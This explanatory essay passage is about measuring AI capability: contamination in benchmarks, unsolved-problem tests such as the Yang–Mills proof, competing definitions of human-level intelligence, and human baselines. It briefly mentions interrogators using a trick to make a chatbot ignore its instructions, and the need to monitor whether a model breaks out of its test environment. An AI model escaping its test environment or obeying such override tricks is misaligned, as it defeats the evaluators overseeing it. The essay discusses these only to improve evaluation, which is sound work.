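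The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak, because nobody knows it. Until recently, such problems were of little use for testing AI because models couldn't solve important ones. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists have long used Yang–Mills equations to describe the forces between particles, but nobody had shown that the equations had a sound mathematical basis. The result answers half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. The other half, known as the mass gap, remained open.

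The proof is also easier to score than most research. The model translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* gives the length as about a million lines of code. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the code addressed the right problem and accepted the proof in November without fully understanding the 1,147-page written version.

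This is much better evidence against the idea that models only repeat memorised answers than any score on an old benchmark could be. How much it shows about a model's general ability depends on what was already known, how OpenAI chose the problem, how much people helped and how often the model fails.

Someone first has to establish that a problem is unsolved. In 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. A website listed the problems as "open" because its owner didn't know of a solution. Such a mistake is very unlikely with a Millennium Prize problem, because many experts follow those problems closely.

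Important parts of a new answer may not be new. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he thought ten people like Balaban could have completed the work by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap. Using earlier work is normal in mathematics and doesn't make the proof less valid, but it affects how much originality to credit to the model.

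Douglas, Gross and the rest of the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the earlier human work had not received proper credit. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI had left it to the outside experts to make sure earlier researchers got credit. Without a full account of sources, readers can't easily tell which ideas came from the model.

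Unpublished work can also make a good part of a solution available to a model, or to the people directing it, while the problem is still officially unsolved. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI's work on a major open problem had built on results that he and a collaborator at Anthropic had not yet made public.

A computer check also doesn't guarantee that the theorem it checks is the one people wanted proved. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, came with a Lean proof that didn't match the written paper. Anders Hansen, who led the team that found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. For Yang–Mills, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills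 Publicity Stunt* that the prize rules exclude this type of existence proof unless it also proves further properties of the theory. His objection is about which question the proof answers, so the proof could still be correct.

Unlike a benchmark score, an announcement of solved problems leaves out the failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. If each group stood for one solved problem and the model had tried 400, its success rate would be 93%. If it had tried 40,000, the rate would be 0.93%. Either rate would be remarkable for research problems, but they would imply very different chances of the model solving the next one.

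In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a group of mathematicians who advise on AI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. The group also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. Companies should also publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, the group says, which would help show how much guidance the model had.

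First Proof, an experiment that began in February 2026, avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the questions in advance. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) describes how Martin Hairer, Lauren Williams and other mathematicians with no ties to AI companies each contributed a question from their own unpublished research. They wanted to see what AI could do without an expert's help. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in the second round, in June. This gives a success rate, but with only ten problems its standard error is about 15 percentage points. Each set can also be used only once, and mathematicians have a limited supply of unpublished results.

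### Reporting what the evaluator controlled

Since no remedy stops every kind of leak, a reader needs to know which ones an evaluator used. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

1. The results for each subgroup of questions, such as common and rare diseases in a medical test.
2. The conditions of the test, including the scaffold, computing budget and number of attempts.
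3. The safeguards against each of the five types of contamination.
4. Whether the evaluator has published a procedure for generating new questions.

For each type of contamination, the evaluator writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". If they write "unknown", they should say whether the information was unverifiable, unchecked or confidential. The "unknown" label lets an outsider who tests a closed model admit that they don't know what was in its training data, which is more useful than leaving the subject out.

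Their audit of 41 documents also shows how much of this information evaluators already publish. The two coders recorded whether each document fully reported an item, mentioned it without enough detail or left it out. The table gives results for the 38 documents in the final analysis. The figures for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents where a model could have found answers during the test.

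| Item | Fully reported | At least mentioned | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Test conditions | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
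| Procedure for new questions | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. Developers' reports on their own models disclosed the least, perhaps because they cover dozens of benchmarks and have little room for detail on each.

Kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers calculated it from 29 of the documents. When one coder rated five documents a second time, the kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.84, so careless coding alone doesn't explain the low figures in the table.

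Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. This is why kappa was zero for derivative and distributional contamination even though the coders agreed 79% of the time on each. A second measure that allows for this imbalance was high for both. The coders mostly agreed that the information was missing, so the audit can't show whether they would agree about documents that included it.

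The second measure was also low for subgroup results and acquired contamination, so rarity doesn't explain those disagreements. The percentages for these two items are less certain because they depend on how a third person settled the disputed cases.

Filling in the form should be easier than coding someone else's document, since evaluators know how they ran their own tests. But they still have to apply the same definitions, which is easy to get wrong. Angulo and colleagues did so in their own sample entry for a medical benchmark, where they marked acquired contamination as "controlled" because the model had no internet access and someone had reviewed its records. Under their rules the correct entry is "unknown", because nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment. Their checking software flags this mistake, but it can't detect a false statement about training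 data that only the developer has seen.

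## Competing definitions of human-level intelligence

Even if an evaluator has ruled out contamination and found no sign of poisoning, whether a high-scoring model has human-level intelligence depends on how that term is defined. Researchers have variously defined it as passing for a person in conversation, achieving many kinds of goals, learning new skills quickly, doing paid work, or having the full range of human mental abilities. These definitions call for different tests, and a model can meet one definition while falling far short of another.

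### Passing for a person

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in a 1950 paper he replaced it with an "imitation game". In the version now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart.

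Turing's main argument for the game is that people credit each other with thought because of what they say and do, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. The game also has a practical advantage over a fixed benchmark, because the interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer.

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the human from the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the condition for passing his test.

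Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to both witnesses. The table shows how often interrogators took the AI system for the human. A figure of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

| AI system | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
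| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four when a prompt told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Without this persona, the same model won only 36% of its games. Its knowledge and reasoning ability hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from how it presented itself.

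Interrogators picked GPT-4o as the human no more often than they picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, although GPT-4o is far more capable. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a very knowledgeable machine has to hide what it knows to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

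The researchers don't think the persona invalidates the result, because a developer could train a model to behave that way without a prompt, and because the model had to seem more human than an actual person to win a game. That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't address the main objection to the definition. A machine can seem human without being as intelligent as a person, and a machine that is more intelligent may not seem human.

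The outcome also depends on how researchers run the game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a replication with 15-minute games, in which some models still passed but by a smaller margin. It also describes another attempt at the three-person version, which had the opposite result. In the original experiment, interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Experts with more time might well identify a model that students mistake for a human.

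### Achieving goals in any environment

Another definition leaves people out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and tried to extract what they had in common. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

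Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and guess differently.

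V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers the infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for each extra bit.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Only 10 counts as correct on an intelligence test, which suggests that a preference for simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents with this preference.

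The definition's great strength is that it could, in principle, put a chatbot, a dog and a person on one scale without giving any of them credit for speaking English. "Human-level" would mean having the same Υ as a person. But nobody can calculate Υ. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no program shorter than the one already found produces it. Some of those shorter programs may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones.

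Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to make the measure practical by estimating it from agents' performance on a sample of randomly generated programs. The estimate depends on the programming language, since an environment that takes a short program in one language may need a much longer one in another.

The weighting is also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence should involve decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Under this weighting, a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so raising V by 0.1 in the 10-bit environment adds as much to Υ as going from total failure to perfect success in about 102 of the 20-bit ones. Running a school or nursing a patient would take an enormously long program to simulate,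 so success at such tasks would add almost nothing to Υ.

### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can solve more problems, but the child may learn faster. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and solving it eventually may take only the patience to try everything.

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula for a system that has reached a given level of skill is

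intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised, priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the practice it has had. If two players become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

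The argument for this definition is that a system trained on enough data can become very good at almost any fixed task and still be unable to learn a new one. For the same reason, a benchmark score is misleading when the system has practised on questions that follow the benchmark's pattern.

Chollet's full formula has the same problem as Υ, because it uses the lengths of shortest programs. He therefore designed a set of puzzles, ARC, that people can solve with little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

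The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the games are scored. On each level, the model gets

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%, and one that needs 26% more gets about 63%. When the test came out, the four leading models reported all scored below 0.4%.

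Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and by November the best models were close to 100% in one of the two setups the ARC Prize Foundation uses. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its *Results* page and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
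| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the older puzzles, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% (ARC-AGI-1) and 95.8% (ARC-AGI-2).

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software made for the benchmark. People remember why they made their last move, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer, but the standard setup is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

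One objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first of Anthropic's leading models developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a Witness game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

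A deeper problem is that the score leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It counts actions in the game but not the computing behind them or the prior training. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also bring years of childhood to the games, along with whatever evolution has built into them, but nobody knows how to put these on the same scale as training data.

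ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that a perfect score on one test meets this definition, and Faisal reports that a fourth test, of the ability to invent new ideas, should appear in early 2027. The definition has stayed the same while the tests have changed, so a new test doesn't raise the standard for AGI, even if it appears to. Failure on simple games is good evidence that a system can't learn everything people can, but success on them is only weak evidence of other skills. The drawback of a definition that covers "any skill" is that it gives no clear point at which testing could stop.

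### Levels instead of a single threshold

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which separates how well a system performs from how broadly. Their five levels of performance are:

1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
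4. Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

A system can reach any of these levels in a narrow area or in general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman in a narrow area, while ChatGPT was general but only at the emerging level.

The scheme lets people describe progress without arguing over a single threshold, and requires them to say whether they mean an unskilled person, a typical professional or a top expert. Its weak point is that "general" is loosely defined. A competent general system has to reach the median on most of a wide range of mental tasks, but Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later work. A model at the 99th percentile on 60% of the tasks and at the 20th on the rest would be a virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but only emerging if it means 90%.

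### Doing paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To measure this, one would give an AI system the tasks that people do for a living, compare its results with people's, and record how much help it needed.

One advantage of the definition is that employers and customers decide which tasks matter, so researchers can't choose tasks that suit a model. Another is that it tracks a consequence many people care about, since a system that met it could replace a large share of workers. A puzzle score can't show whether a system meets the definition, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) observes of OpenAI's own model.

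GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on the test's second version, which has projects from consulting, finance and design. The higher score shows improvement, but it doesn't show whether either model outperforms the professionals, and these three fields are a small part of the economy.

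"Most" is ambiguous here too. An AI system might outperform people at office jobs that account for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours. It would meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. If "work" includes physical jobs, a system also needs a body, or at least control of good robots.

What counts as valuable work also changes over time. In 1800, most people in most countries worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did by hand. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work will become a smaller share of the economy, and people will move to jobs AI can't do. A system could therefore outperform people at most of the work done in 2025 but never at most of the work done in its own time.

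A cruder version uses profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Definition of AGI* that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

### Having the full range of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They build on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests are correlated. Tests with correlated scores seem to draw on a common ability. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory's list of abilities.

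The definition divides intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
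| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
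| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, because it couldn't continually learn from new experience. It also got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds for gaps in a model's abilities, which they think make the model look more general than it is. For example, a developer can put months of documents into a model's prompt to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or give it a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Someone who cares only about what the whole system can do might reply that people also rely on notebooks and libraries.

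The definition is attractive mainly because it is specific. It lists which abilities count and how much, so critics can point to the exact line they disagree with. It also specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can write new questions if the old ones leak.

Because of that flexibility, different graders may give the same model different scores. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, since full marks represent mastery of every domain, which many university graduates lack.

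The most serious objection is that CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and a machine's abilities need not group in the same way. People who score well in one domain usually score well in the others. A person who was perfect at mathematics but could store no new memories would be extremely unusual, yet GPT-5 had this profile. The ten domains may still make a sensible checklist of what people can do, but a test that reliably indicates a broader ability in people may not indicate the same ability in a model.

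Newer models have long overtaken even the one that scored 57%. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Combining the scores

A simple total lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

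Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the calculation instead. He combines the domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each now out of 100%, with a power mean:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest domains more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, which is zero if any score is zero. To avoid choosing one value of p, Fourati averages M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

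The table shows GPT-5's results under several of these methods. The last column shows the results if its score for long-term memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, a case Fourati also considers. His 24% is based on slightly earlier domain scores that average 58%, while the other figures use the current scores.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
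| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Average over p from 0 to 1 | 45% | 57% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 (Fourati) | 24% | 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 30% |

The same ten scores can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at zero. A modest gain in one domain adds 3 points by the first method and 54 by the geometric mean. With the stricter methods, the result would depend heavily on grading decisions, such as whether a model that saves notes to a file deserves some credit for memory storage.

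Fourati's own table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0%, because he replaces any zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. With the current scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives about 15%, but replacing it with 1% gives about 39%, even though no test could distinguish an ability level of 0.0001% from one of 1%.

He argues that his measure is more realistic because 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance. ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen above 95%, and it seems unlikely that models have become nearly perfect in all ten domains over the same period.

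The best argument for the stricter methods is that abilities depend on each other. An assistant that forgets everything overnight can't run a long project, even if it is good at mathematics. But the geometric mean gives absurd results when applied to people. A blind person could score zero for visual processing and would then have no general intelligence by this measure. The same could be true of Henry Molaison, who could no longer form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953 but still did well on intelligence tests.

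The right way to combine the scores depends on the purpose, so no formula can settle how to do it. An employer who needs all ten abilities for one job should look at the model's weakest. Someone who can divide the work between a model and a person may care more about the model's strengths.

### One model under several definitions

Different definitions can give very different verdicts on a model such as GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. It did best in the Turing test. Nobody has tested it against every definition, so some of the other entries use results for newer models.

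| Definition | Was GPT-4.5 human-level? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person | Yes, with a persona | Interrogators chose it over a real person in 73% of games |
| Achieving goals in any environment | Unknown | Nobody can calculate the measure |
| Learning as efficiently as people | Almost certainly not | GPT-5.4, about a year newer, scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Levels of AGI | Yes at the "emerging" level, unproven at "competent" | Morris and colleagues had already rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging |
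| Outperforming people at most paid work | Almost certainly not | It was a chat model that couldn't carry out long projects by itself |
| Having the full range of human abilities | Almost certainly not | The newer GPT-5 scored 57% |

For current models, the first and third rows might be reversed. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but it might do badly in the imitation game without a suitable persona, because interrogators would notice that it knows too much.

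### Whether measurement needs a definition first

The history of temperature suggests that researchers can measure intelligence before they agree on what it is. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists used thermometers for about two centuries before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature.

The earliest instruments for measuring temperature showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Makers later added numbers by marking two fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and dividing the space between them evenly. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both points disagreed in between, because the two liquids expand differently. To find out which was right, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

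In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by reasoning that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other, even when made of different materials. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. Scientists could then use this scale to correct the air thermometers that had helped them develop it.

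Measurement also changed how scientists understood heat. In the 18th century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which showed that heat and temperature are different things. Tests of AI might similarly show that "intelligence" is several different quantities, as GPT-5's uneven profile suggests.

The comparison with measuring temperature has limits. Even poor thermometers mostly gave the same answer about which of two things was hotter, but different tests of intelligence often rank systems differently. GPT-4o and ELIZA, for example, got similar results in the imitation game. Developers can also train a model on a test once they know its format, whereas publishing the boiling point of water doesn't change it.

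The history of temperature offers less help with defining "human-level", because the term describes a threshold. Doctors can measure temperature accurately and still use different cut-offs for a fever. Similarly, researchers can measure memory, reasoning or speed of learning, and improve their tests, without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. But better tests won't settle which of these abilities a model needs to count as human-level, or how much of each.

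## Comparing a model's score with a human's

Whether a model is "better than humans" at a test can depend on which people it is compared with. It did for GPT-4 on the bar exam, which most US states require people to pass before they can practise law.

### One score, four percentiles

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile of test takers. In 2024, the researcher Eric Martínez pointed out that this percentile fits results from the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, so the February group tends to score lower than other candidates. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

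| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score was still high enough to pass, but it was slightly below the middle among people who had passed, and its essay score was near the bottom. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded, so the last column is less certain.

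Which of these percentiles is relevant depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model could qualify needs only the pass mark, while someone choosing between the model and a new lawyer should look at the last row. Even that row leaves out lawyers with 20 years' experience, who might do worse on the exam but serve a client better. Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" similarly requires someone to decide which adults to test.

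"Experts" can be ambiguous too. Suppose a test covers ten subjects, and a specialist in any one of them gets 80% in that subject and 40% in the others. A single specialist scores 44% on the whole test. If each specialist answers only the questions in their own subject, the group scores 80%. A model that gets 60% in every subject scores higher than any single specialist on the whole test but lower than each specialist in their own subject, so it could accurately be described as either above or below expert level.

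### Time, tools and attempts

A small group of people gives only a rough baseline. If ten people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points on either side of that average, so a model that scores 8 points above it may be no better than the population the ten people came from.

Motivation also affects human scores. Online workers who earn a fixed amount per question have a reason to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work. A low human score may therefore reflect low effort rather than low ability.

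Extra attempts can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Comparing that 92% with the score of people who had one attempt would be misleading, unless the model would get five attempts in practice and there were a way to pick out the correct answer.

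Identical conditions are not always the fairest. A one-hour limit seriously constrains a person writing an essay but hardly affects a model that can write one in seconds. An evaluator could instead give both the same budget, or give each the tools it would normally have at work. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the evaluator made.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, turns several of these points into requirements. Developers should state how they recruited participants, how many took part and what qualifications they had. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

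Reporting often falls short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had no human baseline.

### When equal ability gives unequal scores

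Even with the right people and fair conditions, the same score may mean different things for a person and a model. Psychologists call the property needed for a fair comparison measurement invariance. A test has it if members of two groups with equal ability can expect equal scores:

E[X | θ, g] = E[X | θ]

Here X is the score, θ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, and g is the group. The formula means that once you know someone's ability, knowing their group shouldn't change the score you expect. A stricter version requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average. A mathematics test full of long English word problems would fail this condition when comparing native speakers with recent immigrants, because an immigrant who was just as good at mathematics would score lower because of the English.

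*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog taking an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. A human exam can similarly underestimate a language model, for instance if the model can't see a diagram properly. But researchers worry more about exams that overestimate models.

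Suppose an exam is meant to measure how well someone can apply the law to a new case. Half of the questions test knowledge of legal rules, and the other half test applying them to new cases. A person gets 60% on both halves. A model that applies the law equally well also gets 60% on the new cases, but it gets 95% on the rules because it was trained on huge amounts of legal text. An examiner who had only tested people would see the model's total of 77.5% and conclude that it was better than the person at applying the law.

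*How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) identifies two assumptions that make exams useful for people. The first is that candidates can't memorise vast amounts of text related to the questions, which is doubtful for models even when no exam questions have leaked. The second is that people who answer a question correctly can apply the same understanding to new situations. This is why an employer can learn something about years of future work from a two-day exam.

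Mitchell tested the second assumption on ChatGPT. A Wharton business school professor had given it an A+ on an exam question, so she wrote another question that tested the same concept in different words. ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. This was only one question and a very old model, but she also describes more systematic evidence from "false-belief" tasks, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. GPT-4 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, and it solved nearly all of the 40 tasks in the original study. Other researchers then tested models on controlled variations of the tasks and concluded that the models were relying on shallow shortcuts.

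Newer models may well pass the variations that GPT-4 failed. Mitchell's argument still applies to them, because it is about what an exam score is evidence for. Experience with human candidates shows which other skills tend to go with a high score. Researchers have to check whether the same skills go with a high score in models, and perhaps check again for each new generation, since training methods keep changing.

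Evaluators can check whether a test is fair to both people and models by matching those with the same total score and looking for questions that one group gets wrong more often. Psychologists do this routinely with groups of people. But the method assumes that most of the test is fair. If a model's training made every question easier by the same amount, no question would stand out. Evaluators would then need evidence from outside the test, such as how well people and models with equal exam scores do the actual work.

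Another way is to borrow methods from research on children, an idea Mitchell takes from the cognitive scientist Michael Frank. An evaluator tests altered versions of each question, as Angulo and colleagues also propose, and systematically varies the underlying concept. This can test an assumption built into the exam, that a correct answer carries over to related problems.

### What an average hides

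A person who can beat a chess grandmaster will almost certainly beat a beginner. Burden imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Its average result might be excellent, but it would be hard to say whether it was good at chess or to predict how it would do against the next opponent.

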